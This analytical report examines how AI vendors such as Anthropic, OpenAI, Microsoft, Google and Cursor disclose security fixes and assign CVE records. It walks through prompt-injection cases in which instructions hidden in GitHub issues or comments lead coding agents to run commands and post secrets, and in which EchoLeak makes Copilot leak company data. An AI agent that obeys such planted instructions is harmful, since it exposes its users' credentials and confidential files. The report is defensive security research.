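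Backslash had found every one of the fixes in Anthropic's public changelog, but CyberScoop's *AI's constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026) made them sound more secret by reporting that Anthropic "did not publicize them".

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 Aonan Guan, who also reported the two sandbox flaws, published an attack he called Comment and Control, which worked on products from three companies. He developed it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Each company had to decide what to publish about much the same problem.

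The products were AI agents that work inside GitHub, where developers store code, discuss problems ("issues") and propose changes. The agents read this material automatically, and on many projects anyone can write it, so an attacker can hide instructions in a title or comment. The agents follow the instructions, run commands on the machines they are working on, find passwords or access keys there, and post them on GitHub, where the attacker can read them. The victim doesn't have to do anything, except with GitHub's own agent, which someone must first assign to the issue.

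SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion column, together give this account of the replies:

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
| Where the instructions were | Title of a proposed change | Title and comments of an issue | Invisible comment in an issue |
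| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Reply | Confirmed it and rated it critical | Confirmed it | First could not reproduce it, then called it a known limitation of the design |
| Reported change | Blocked one command, `ps`, and updated its documentation | Added warnings to the model's instructions | None |
| CVE ID or advisory | None | None | None |

The last row is The Register's finding as of 19 April 2026. No later advisory is known. The July list for Claude Code has nothing resembling the attack, but this is weak evidence that none was published, because the list covers only the main repository and Anthropic's security reviewer is a separate tool.

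Anthropic and Google each made a fix without publishing an advisory. GitHub paid a bounty for the report, but there is no sign that it changed its product. Using bounties to estimate unrecorded fixes would therefore give a count of three here, when the evidence supports two.

Even those two fixes are partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's new instructions left the agent with the same tools as before, and that the attack on Anthropic's product should still work in principle if the attacker rewrote the hidden text. He had not tried to break Anthropic's repair completely, so he was judging the design, not reporting a retest. His judgement is reasonable, since `ps` only lists running programs and the agent kept its other tools.

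Google did keep its own record. According to a copy of Guan's post at ThreatCluster, the report is number 1609699 in Google's bounty programme, and Google credits five people for it. The record helps the researchers prove what they found, but it doesn't give users of the Gemini agent a notice or a version number.

Comment and Control can't show how often companies omit an advisory. Guan chose the three products, and the omissions became known because he published. If he had accepted the bounties without publishing, The Register would have had nothing to check.

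### Policies at 264 AI vendors

A much larger study is about the step before a fix, when someone outside the company tries to report a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 companies that make AI models, AI applications or tools for building them, all taken from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. The researchers searched bounty platforms, websites' standard contact files and each company's own pages for a policy on reporting vulnerabilities.

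They found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. The researchers then sorted all 264 into three profiles:

| Profile | Companies | Approach to reports of AI flaws | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Explain which AI flaws they accept, or where else to send them | Model providers |
| Silent | 115 | Have a way to report flaws but don't mention AI | Makers of generative AI applications |
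| Restrictive | 103 | Reject reports of AI flaws, or have no reporting channel | Data science platforms |

"Silent" here describes the wording of a company's policy, not its fixes. A company with a silent policy may still publish an advisory for every flaw it repairs.

The study measures policies, and a good policy doesn't guarantee a public record. Piao and colleagues name nine companies that give the most support to people who report AI flaws. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, are among them, yet none of the three products in Comment and Control got an advisory. A company with no reporting channel could still announce every flaw its own staff find, though it would get fewer outside reports and so probably have less to announce.

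The policies suggest that records will be scarcest for fixes to unsafe model behaviour. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of that. But only 3 of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, and only 1 of 7 accepted reports of hallucinations. Reports of unsafe behaviour are therefore the least likely to enter the process that leads to an advisory, so an estimate of coverage based on advisories would leave out most behavioural fixes. The data run to August 2025, and companies had been revising these policies often, so the exact shares have probably changed.

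### How often do ordinary software projects leave out the record?

Anthropic has supplied a normal rate to compare with the counts so far, although it is for open-source software rather than Anthropic's own products. The company uses Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, reports them to the volunteers and companies who maintain the code, and publishes running totals on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the totals for 22 May 2026. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 that the maintainers had patched. Of the 97 patched vulnerabilities, 88 (91%) had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory. The maintainers had released fixes for the other nine without an advisory.

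This is closer to a true coverage figure than anything available for an AI product. Anthropic found the flaws itself, so it could count the fixes that maintainers made without publishing a record.

Still, 91% is probably higher than the usual rate. Maintainers had patched only 6% of the reported flaws by that date, and those who patch fastest may also be the most careful about publishing. Anthropic prioritized the more severe flaws, which are more likely to get an advisory. Its policy is to publish the details itself after a waiting period, so maintainers gained little by staying quiet. The total also leaves out every flaw that maintainers found themselves, where no outsider was waiting for an announcement.

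More recent totals can't be used to update the figure because they don't show how many patched flaws have a public record. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of 629 patches. It also listed 733 identifiers (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories). There are more identifiers than patches because Anthropic now also counts identifiers for unpatched flaws, and because one flaw can have both kinds. Nearly every patched flaw could have a record if few flaws have both, but at least 126 patched flaws have neither if every flaw with a CVE record also has a GitHub advisory. Anthropic could settle this by publishing an updated version of the number it gave in May.

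The best recent evidence on silent fixes in open-source code comes from *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which examined 832 CVEs in Maven, the main collection of shared Java libraries. In 361 cases (43%), the code change that repaired the flaw had no link to a public report, discussion or other information about the vulnerability. Hasan and colleagues call these silent fixes. Guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend them because a commit that mentions a vulnerability can alert attackers before users have the new version.

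All 361 flaws have a public record because the researchers started from a list of CVEs. The 43% is therefore the share of recorded flaws whose fix was silent in the code. No study that starts from CVEs can count fixes for flaws that never got one. The public record usually came after the fix, but it came first for 21 of the 332 silent fixes with complete dates. The 43% is consistent with the 9% without an identifier on Anthropic's dashboard, because a maintainer can say nothing about a flaw in the commit and publish an advisory a month later.

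A single fix is a poor basis for judging a company. Of the 257 projects in the study, 51 had made some repairs silently and others openly, and those 51 accounted for 59% of all the CVEs. They also tended to be the busiest and most popular projects. Anthropic was similarly inconsistent with the sandbox fixes in Claude Code.

The Maven data also gives some idea of how much a missing record matters. Hasan and colleagues could date 1,677 cases in which another project updated to the repaired version of a library, and 85% of those updates came after the flaw appeared in the National Vulnerability Database. The public record may not have prompted most of them, since in a sample of updates with a written discussion, only 7% mentioned the vulnerability and most were routine. Projects that used an automatic update tool took a median of 10.4 days to adopt a repaired release, compared with 110.6 days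 for projects without one. That agrees with Pik's observation that quiet fixes most expose people who deliberately delay updates, often because they are careful about change.

### Records that arrive late

A fix may get a public record more than a year after its release. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of programs that isolate code written by AI, describes this pattern in gVisor, a sandbox that Google develops. The developers wrote one fix on 10 November 2023 and released it two days later, but its CVE record appeared 445 days after the release. A count of gVisor's unrecorded fixes made during 2024 would have included this one, although it had a record by February 2025. The developers of three similar programs, runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, nearly always published the advisory and the fixed version on the same day.

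AI companies' records can lag too. Anthropic published its advisory for CVE-2026-39861 in April 2026, more than a month after releasing the version that fixed the flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), which covers a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, is dated 14 April 2026, although the number belongs to the 2025 series. Another Codex flaw came from Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), OpenAI received the report on 2 June, and the advisory and CVE ID became public 100 days later, so a count of Codex advisories in August would have missed it.

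The delays and differences in how much each company publishes make it risky to compare companies over a short period. CyberScoop counted 16 Claude Code releases in the first half of June 2026 and 6 for Codex, so Anthropic had more chances both to fix flaws and to introduce them. Databases can also contain duplicate entries. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Openai/Codex package* has two entries for 2025 with the same title and description of a sandbox flaw, and a program that counted entries would probably count one flaw twice. Nobody seems to have repeated Backslash's work on Claude Code for Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI. Until someone does, Anthropic's longer list of published fixes is no evidence that its product is less safe, and as Pik points out, companies with shorter lists may be disclosing less.

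## Why do some fixes get no CVE record?

The number of CVE records for a product depends on its flaws and on who decides which of them deserve a record. If the product's maker is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it usually decides, and the rules require very little of it until someone makes the flaw public.

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules uses "must" for duties and "should" for recommendations. Company policies differ mostly in how they treat the recommendations.

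### How a flaw gets a number

A CNA first decides whether the problem is a vulnerability. Behaviour that doesn't affect security should not count. Insecure default settings should count, especially if they surprise users or let an attacker in directly, but a CNA may exempt defaults that are well documented and widely known. If a supplier concludes that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign a number so that people can discuss the problem under one name.

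The CNA also has to determine whether the flaw will become public. Clause 4.2.2.2 recommends disclosing the flaw and assigning a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm or if outsiders need to act or assess their risk, but it doesn't require either step. If the company doesn't intend to disclose the flaw and nobody else is likely to, it must not assign an ID. A company can therefore find and fix a serious flaw, tell no one, and still comply with every mandatory rule.

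Outsiders who want a number must first ask the CNA closest to the product. What happens after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is public. (A Root, in the table, is an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs.)

| Situation | What follows under version 4.2.0 |
|---|---|
| The flaw is public, and the CNA refuses, has announced in advance that it will refuse, or doesn't answer within 72 hours | A Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must get another CNA to assign a number, within 72 hours of learning of the refusal |
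| The flaw is not public, and the CNA says it is not a vulnerability | The person who asked must use the dispute procedure |
| The flaw is not public, and the CNA accepts that it is a vulnerability but won't assign a number | The person who asked may assign one, if they are a CNA with the right scope, or may ask a "CNA of last resort" to assign and publish |

MITRE, which runs a CNA of last resort, publishes records only for flaws that are already public, so a finder who is refused a number elsewhere usually has to publish the details to get one. That can be awkward for someone who reported through a bug bounty, because under rules such as Anthropic's, finders are asked to keep quiet until the company agrees. Under a new clause in version 4.2.0, a CNA must offer a way to request a number without terms that interfere with assigning it and publishing the record. A CNA that doesn't offer one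 loses its right to decide first.

The CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, discussed the 72-hour limit in January and recorded that the period should start only once someone has determined that the flaw is a vulnerability, rather than when the finder reports it. The August rules still require a Root to step in if the CNA "does not respond within 72 hours", and their list of changes includes nothing about when the period starts. If the Board's reading holds, a company can delay the deadline by putting off the decision about whether a flaw is a vulnerability.

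Many CNAs have a "bug bar", a level of risk below which they don't assign CVE numbers. If a CNA refuses a number on that ground and the finder wins the dispute, the case still has to wait, because MITRE treats it as an ordinary request and ranks it with the others in its queue.

### Do disputes work?

Under the CVE Program's dispute policy, a complaint starts with the CNA and can go up through its Root to a council of Roots (CVE Program, 2022). The programme updated the policy in August 2025 (CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2025).

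People do appeal these refusals, and sometimes they win. The case that the CVE Board discussed in January 2026 began when a software maker didn't regard a reported problem as a vulnerability. Another CNA took the researcher's case to the Root and eventually published the record itself. The minutes omit the names of both organisations. A reporter also escalated a refusal by the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data. One of its developers, bagder, posted MITRE's notice of the escalation and explained that the team "just didn't consider the flaw CVE material because of the circumstances".

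The CVE Board has also discussed records that stay permanently marked as disputed. Some members wanted a panel with several points of view to make final decisions, while others thought it more useful to leave both sides' arguments in the record for readers.

CyberScoop asked Alec Summers, a principal cybersecurity engineer at MITRE, about the worry that CNAs might use their position to hide flaws. Summers answered that "there are plenty of things in the ecosystem to prevent that from happening" and pointed to the dispute policy. That is a fair answer for flaws that outsiders find, but the policy doesn't help when a company's own staff find and repair a flaw, because nobody outside knows there is anything to dispute. Penalties are also unlikely. A Root must review serious or repeated breaches, and the Board may withdraw a company's CNA status, but ignoring a rule that says "should" is not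 obviously a breach.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. Under the policy it published on 20 November 2025, it generally assigns them to flaws in software that it distributes, which is why flaws in Codex CLI have CVE numbers (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also promises a public page that lists its confirmed CVEs.

OpenAI's CVE policy covers only flaws "discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes". OpenAI assigns CVE numbers only to flaws that are exploitable and important, and it will generally not reserve one for a server-side issue. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unsafe model behaviour.

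A company that leaves flaws found by its own staff out of CVE records doesn't break the rules, but it does go against the recommendation to disclose them. This may be the largest gap in the policy for anyone counting fixes, because a company with a good security team will find many flaws before outsiders do.

The server-side exclusion is harder to defend. Clause 4.2.3 forbids a CNA from basing its decision solely on the type of technology, and gives cloud and artificial intelligence as examples. OpenAI could argue that the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, or that "server-side" is shorthand for flaws that require no action from users, which is a factor the rules do recognise. But the need for user action is only one of the two grounds for disclosure, and significant harm is enough by itself. OpenAI would break the clause if it refused a CVE number to a public flaw only because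 the flaw was on its servers, but not if it refused because the flaw was minor, and outsiders seldom learn which reason applied.

By announcing its practice in advance, OpenAI may also have made it faster to get around. Once a server-side flaw is public, someone who wants a number could argue that OpenAI has already documented its refusal, so a Root must take up the case without waiting 72 hours. Because OpenAI said "generally", it could answer that it hasn't refused anything yet.

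The rules give better support for excluding jailbreaks. Under clause 4.1.6, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability. This fits a filter that screens prompts for dangerous requests, since nobody expects it to catch every one. The clause applies less clearly to a refusal trained into the model, which isn't really a detection technique. OpenAI could instead rely on clause 4.1.2, under which a vulnerability should have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. A user who gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon has obtained dangerous information but hasn't gained access to anyone's computer.

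Clause 4.1.6 makes an exception if the technique is fundamentally ineffective or if its implementation has a specific flaw. For example, if a coding error made a filter skip every message above a certain length, that would be an ordinary software flaw in a safety system, and the rules would favour giving it a CVE ID. OpenAI's policy excludes "policy bypasses" but doesn't specify whether that includes such errors. Prompt injection that steals data is a different case because the victim loses confidential information. OpenAI doesn't list it among the exclusions, and Microsoft has given CVE IDs to such flaws.

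### Cloud flaws at Microsoft and Google

OpenAI's approach to server-side flaws used to be standard among cloud providers. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that providers did not disclose flaws they had repaired unless customers had to act, because they assumed that customers with nothing to install did not need to know. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act.

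Lisa Olson, who wrote the announcement, based it on the "or" between the two grounds for disclosure. Significant harm is a separate ground, so a serious flaw should get a CVE number whether or not customers have to act. Olson's reading follows the text closely, and she was on the CVE Board by January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud adopted the same policy for critical flaws.

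The two companies have since handled flaws on their own servers in different ways:

| Flaw | Company | Company's rating | CVE ID | Notice from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Microsoft | Critical | CVE-2025-32711 | Advisory |
| Missing entries in the Copilot audit log (2025) | Microsoft | Important | None | None |
| Takeover of other customers' code repositories in BigQuery and related services (2026) | Google | Critical | CVE-2026-14934 | Bulletin |
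| Takeover of a project through Integration Connectors (patched December 2025) | Google | High | CVE-2026-4644 | Bulletin |
| Unauthorised access to data in Looker Studio (2025) | Google | High | None listed | Bulletin |

Google sometimes goes further than its policy requires. It announced the BigQuery flaw with a CVE number in its *Security bulletins*, as promised, but Google Cloud also gave a number to the Integration Connectors flaw, which it rated only High. The Looker Studio flaws had the same rating but no number in Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* for September 2025. Customers could still read about them there, but tools that search the CVE catalogue won't find a bulletin without a number. Even so, these customers got far more information than Microsoft's customers did in the audit-log case.

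#### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Security found a way to make it send such information to an attacker without the victim clicking on anything. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and published an advisory telling customers they didn't need to do anything. Microsoft issued the CVE record itself, as the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). The record, which GCVE reproduces, has the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

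EchoLeak was an AI flaw on Microsoft's own servers that needed no action from customers, and Microsoft had no trouble recording it in the CVE catalogue. This is a good argument against OpenAI's policy, which would generally have left the same flaw in ChatGPT without a CVE number.

Microsoft did this again in 2026, when it issued CVE-2026-24301 for another Copilot flaw that required no customer action. SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which followed that June, let attackers steal emails and authentication codes through specially made links, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

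#### The Copilot audit log

An audit log lists who opened which file, so a company can investigate a leak or prove that it followed privacy law. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the technology chief of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving an entry in the log. A user could cause this deliberately by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Korman found the flaw by accident while testing a product that depended on the log, which suggests that ordinary users had been causing gaps without knowing it.

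Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account of what followed. Copilot's behaviour changed on 10 July, while the report's official status was still "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft said that the full fix would arrive on 17 August. When Korman asked about a CVE number, Microsoft replied that it gave numbers only to fixes that customers had to act on, and that this one would reach Copilot automatically. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's own policy. Microsoft then said instead that the flaw fell below the threshold for a CVE number because it was "important" and not "critical". On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to tell customers either.

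Microsoft's second reason matches its 2024 policy, as Korman concedes, but it doesn't address the other half of the clause, which recommends disclosure when people outside the company need to assess their risk. Customers plainly needed to do so here, because the fix made new log entries reliable but couldn't restore the missing ones. A hospital or bank that relied on its July log still had an incomplete record. Customers may have work to do even when they have nothing to install, and in this case only Microsoft could have told all of them.

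The flaw had also been public for a year when Microsoft refused the CVE number. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. When a flaw is public, a Root must make its own decision if someone brings a refusal to it. Neither Pistachio nor heise online reports that anyone brought Microsoft's refusal to a Root.

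### Would there be too many records?

Companies also worry about publishing too many CVE records. OpenAI excludes extra precautions, faulty settings and informational findings. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that some customers don't want to spend time on records that require no action from them.

The worry is reasonable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, who counted an average of 174 new CVE records a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025. He expected about 70,000 for the year. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, the US agency that pays for the programme, said that some AI tools find valid flaws and others find "things with less value". In the discussion of curl's dispute, another developer remarked that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV", which gives finders their own reason to ask for numbers.

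But AI companies' own flaws make up a tiny share of new CVE records. If Anthropic had given a separate CVE number to each of the thirty-odd security fixes that Backslash Security counted in two months of Claude Code releases, it would have added roughly one record to every 2,000 expected that year. Microsoft also made extra records easier to ignore. It added a column to its update guide that shows whether customers have to act, so administrators can filter out records that require no action.

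The CVE Program differs from OpenAI on minor flaws, at least those that AI companies find in other people's software. CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for a six-month trial in which AI companies can assign CVE IDs to those flaws. Any public disclosure that meets the criteria should get an ID "regardless of severity level". The trial limits volume by barring participants from assigning IDs to flaws that don't matter in realistic use. A company that joined could end up recording minor flaws in other people's software more readily than minor flaws in its own.

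### What changed when Anthropic became a CNA?

According to Callahan, Anthropic's scope as a CNA is vulnerabilities in the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Because services are included, the scope covers flaws on Anthropic's own servers as well as in programs like Claude Code.

The scope that Callahan describes doesn't cover flaws in other people's code, although he presents the appointment mainly as a way to number the thousands that Claude models find there. A flaw that Claude finds in the FreeBSD operating system, for example, is not in an Anthropic product. The CVE Program created its trial for that kind of work, but even in the trial, an AI company must not number a flaw if the product's maker is a CNA.

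For its own products, Anthropic now has duties that it didn't have when Aonan Guan reported the two sandbox flaws. It must:

- publish a policy that explains how it assigns numbers
- name a public contact and answer requests for numbers in good time
- tell the person who reported a flaw which number it has received
- keep what it publishes about a flaw consistent with the CVE record

It should also correct records that turn out to be materially wrong.

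In exchange, Anthropic can now choose the wording and severity score of its own records. GitHub wrote the earlier records for Claude Code and the sandbox library, so an organisation outside Anthropic at least had to agree to both. Anthropic can also decide that a report describes intended behaviour, and the finder then has to dispute that decision with a Root. Anthropic knows its products better than GitHub does, so its records could become more precise, but fewer people will check them before publication.

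The host-name flaw would be a useful test because it is public and still has no CVE record. Anyone can ask Anthropic for a CVE number. If Anthropic refuses or doesn't answer, a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. That should be easy, because Anthropic has told reporters that its own security team found and fixed the flaw.

### "Works as designed": Cursor

Some requests fail earlier, because the company doesn't accept that its product has a flaw. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, made by the company Anysphere. When a developer opened a project on Windows, Cursor looked for Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code, in places that included the project's own folder. If an attacker had put a malicious program called git.exe there, Cursor ran it without a warning or a prompt. The security company Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows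 calculator, and new calculator windows kept appearing while the project was open.

According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and heard nothing for a month. Cursor's security chief then said an automatic invitation to its HackerOne bounty programme had failed. Mindgard resubmitted the report on 15 January 2026, and HackerOne closed it the next day as "Informative and out of scope". Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the attack and reopened the report the same day. Cursor did not answer later requests for updates, and Mindgard published the full details on 14 July, 211 days after its first report.

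Cursor first told reporters "we are addressing this", according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. It soon published a fuller statement, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, which apologised for the silence but defended the decision. Cursor argued that customers choose which projects to open and share responsibility for what is in them. Those who handle untrusted projects can switch on Workspace Trust, which opens unknown folders in a restricted mode.

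Mindgard's reply in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* is persuasive on the main point. Developers open unfamiliar projects every day to read them, and they don't expect reading to run anything. They can't share responsibility for a decision the software never shows them. Workspace Trust was off by default, and the restricted mode disables the AI features that people use Cursor for. Mindgard also lists several Git tools whose makers had fixed the same kind of mistake. Mindgard sells security testing for AI products, so it gains from the attention, but its demonstration was easy to repeat, and HackerOne repeated it.

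Cursor can decide what its bounty pays for, but that decision doesn't affect whether a flaw is a vulnerability under the CVE rules, which say that defaults allowing direct exploitation should count. Another CNA, VulnCheck, evidently judged that this flaw qualified. *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), VulnCheck's official record of CVE-2026-63093, appeared three days after Mindgard's article. It credits Mindgard and rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10. In August Cursor changed the editor so that it no longer runs a copy of Git from the project folder, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. It announced this in an update to the forum post where it had called the report out of scope.

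The flaw got a CVE number within three days of being made public, after seven months of private reports had failed to get one. The rules make this likely, because a Root has to act on a refusal to assign a number only when the flaw is public. They also give finders a reason to publish before a fix exists. In this case, doing so left Windows users exposed to a documented attack for weeks.

### "Works as designed": MCP

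The dispute over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI models to outside tools, is more evenly balanced. An application can start such a tool on its own machine by running a command from its settings, and Anthropic's official programming kits run whatever command the settings contain. An attacker who can change the settings, for instance through a web form that feeds into them, can run any command.

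In April 2026 OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a critical flaw in the protocol itself. OX ran commands on six live platforms and reported flaws to the makers of many products that use MCP. It also asked Anthropic to change the kits so they ran only approved commands. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and the design a secure default. It said developers are responsible for checking what goes into the settings.

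Clause 4.2.14 of the CVE rules covers almost exactly this case. It applies when products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. Each vulnerable product must get its own CVE number if there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification; otherwise, they must all share one number. The numbering here therefore depends on whether a careful developer can use Anthropic's kits safely.

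OX's own evidence suggests that MCP can be used securely. It lists three products as patched, although Anthropic hadn't changed the protocol, and it advises developers to block outside input to the settings or allow only pre-approved commands. The CVE numbers OX lists all went to individual products rather than to MCP, as the clause requires if a secure way exists. OX reports ten CVEs, but its table gives the same number to two products, Bisheng and Jaaz, so only nine are different.

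Anthropic's design is still open to criticism. OX argues that one change to the official kits would have protected every product built on them, while the current design relies on each developer to avoid the same mistake. Many evidently didn't, and OX listed ten products, six of them as reported but not patched. Anthropic could reply that a program for starting other programs has to run commands, and that a fixed list of approved commands would break legitimate uses. The CVE rules can't settle who should prevent the mistake, because they only determine who gets a CVE number.

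Whether a fix gets a CVE record can depend on how the company describes it. If Anthropic added a list of approved commands to its kits next year and still regarded the old behaviour as intended, it could announce the change as a new feature, without an advisory or a CVE ID. If it said the change was meant to close a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that a vulnerability had existed, and there would be grounds for a CVE record.

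## When a fix is recorded, are the details right?

People use a record's product name to decide whether a flaw affects them, its version numbers to decide what to install, and its severity score to decide how soon to install it. Researchers have found errors in all three fields. Most of their measurements cover records about ordinary software, and nobody seems to have published an error rate for records about AI frameworks or coding agents.

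### Product names

In a 2019 USENIX Security paper, Dong and colleagues compared vulnerability reports with entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). According to *VulCPE* (2025), they found significant inconsistencies in the software versions, and only a fraction of the CVE summaries matched the NVD. *Cleaning the NVD* (2020) reported inconsistent vendor and product names, dates, severity scores and flaw types. Some of this has probably improved, because CNAs now enter names and versions in separate fields, so fewer people have to extract them from prose.

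Vendor names still differ between databases. In February 2026 GitHub published a record of CVE-2026-25723, a flaw in Claude Code. CVE Program's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Piped sed Command* (2026) lists the vendor as "anthropics", the name of Anthropic's GitHub account. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in Claude Code* (2026) uses "Anthropic", and GitHub's earlier record for the sandbox library used "anthropic-experimental". A program that searches for one exact vendor name will miss flaws filed under the others, and the company running it may conclude that it has nothing to fix. NIST's standard product names are meant to prevent this, but NIST now adds them only to priority records.

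### Affected versions

A company usually knows which release contains its fix. Finding the release that first contained the flaw is much harder, because someone has to identify the code change that introduced it, perhaps from years earlier.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, measured how hard it is to identify which versions of a program a flaw affects. Two experts traced 1,128 flaws in nine widely used projects, including the Linux kernel and curl, to the changes that introduced them. Each flaw took about half an hour, and the experts at first disagreed on 12% of them. The best of 12 automated tools tested on the same flaws found the exact set of affected versions for 44.9% of them, and combinations of tools stayed below 60%. Many of these tools look up the history of the lines that a fix deleted, but a fix that adds a missing check may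 not delete any.

Those percentages describe tools, and published records may be more or less accurate. The most direct recent evidence about the records comes from Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*. They built a tool that can also trace fixes consisting only of added lines, used it to audit the NVD, the main US vulnerability database, and reported 16 records with wrong affected versions. The NVD confirmed and corrected all 16. This shows that such errors can remain in the database until someone looks for them, but it doesn't give an error rate.

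Links from records to code can also be wrong. *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits* (2025) reviewed 442 code changes that the security company Snyk's database had linked to NVD records as fixes. It confirmed 87.7% of them, so about one link in eight led to a change that wasn't the fix. Anyone who used one of those links to work out which versions were affected would have started from the wrong code.

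A record can leave users exposed by omitting an affected version, or cause them unnecessary work by including a safe one. Companies often avoid omitting affected versions by listing every release before the fix, as GitHub did for CVE-2026-25723 with "< 2.0.55". This protects users, but it gives researchers only an upper limit on how long the flaw existed.

Range errors can also distort tests of security tools. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) uses the version ranges in OSV as the correct answers to grade scanners. If a range in OSV is too wide, a scanner that correctly reports a version as safe is marked wrong.

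The tracing methods need a project's full code history, so outsiders can't use them on Claude Code and have to test its releases one by one.

### Severity scores

Most records use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains. In version 3.1 the scorer makes eight choices about a flaw, and a formula turns them into a number from 0 to 10. For an attack that stays within the flawed component, the formula has two parts:

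- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The other letters stand for how the attacker reaches the target (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a victim has to take part (UI). Easier attacks get higher values. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Version 4.0 replaced this formula with a table based on experts' rankings, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

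CVE-2026-25723, a flaw in Claude Code, has three published severity scores. GitHub's is in the CVE record, another is in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026), and the NVD's is shown in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026). Claude Code did not properly check commands that passed text to `sed`, a text-editing program. If the user had set edits to be accepted automatically, an attacker could use this to write files outside the project or in the folder that holds Claude Code's settings.

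| Score from | CVSS version | Score | Conditions for the attack | Assumed damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4.0 | 7.7, High | A special condition; the victim plays a passive part | High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| GitLab | 3.1 | 8.8, High | No privileges; the victim has to take part | High loss of all three |
| NVD | 3.1 | 6.5, Medium | Low privileges; the victim does nothing | High loss of integrity only |

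GitLab and the NVD disagree about whether the attack requires low privileges and whether it requires the victim's help, but these differences cancel out. Either requirement has the value 0.62 if present and 0.85 if absent, and each organization counts only one of them, so exploitability is 2.8 in both scores. The whole 2.3-point gap comes from the assumed damage, which adds 5.9 points to GitLab's score and 3.6 to the NVD's.

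Both assumptions about damage are defensible. The flaw directly allows an attacker only to change files, which is a loss of integrity. But someone who can write to an agent's settings may be able to plant commands there that steal or delete data. CISA took this broader view and described the technical impact as "total". OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) rates the flaw High and vuln.today rates it Medium, so a company that patches High flaws before Medium ones would fix it sooner if it relied on OSV's record.

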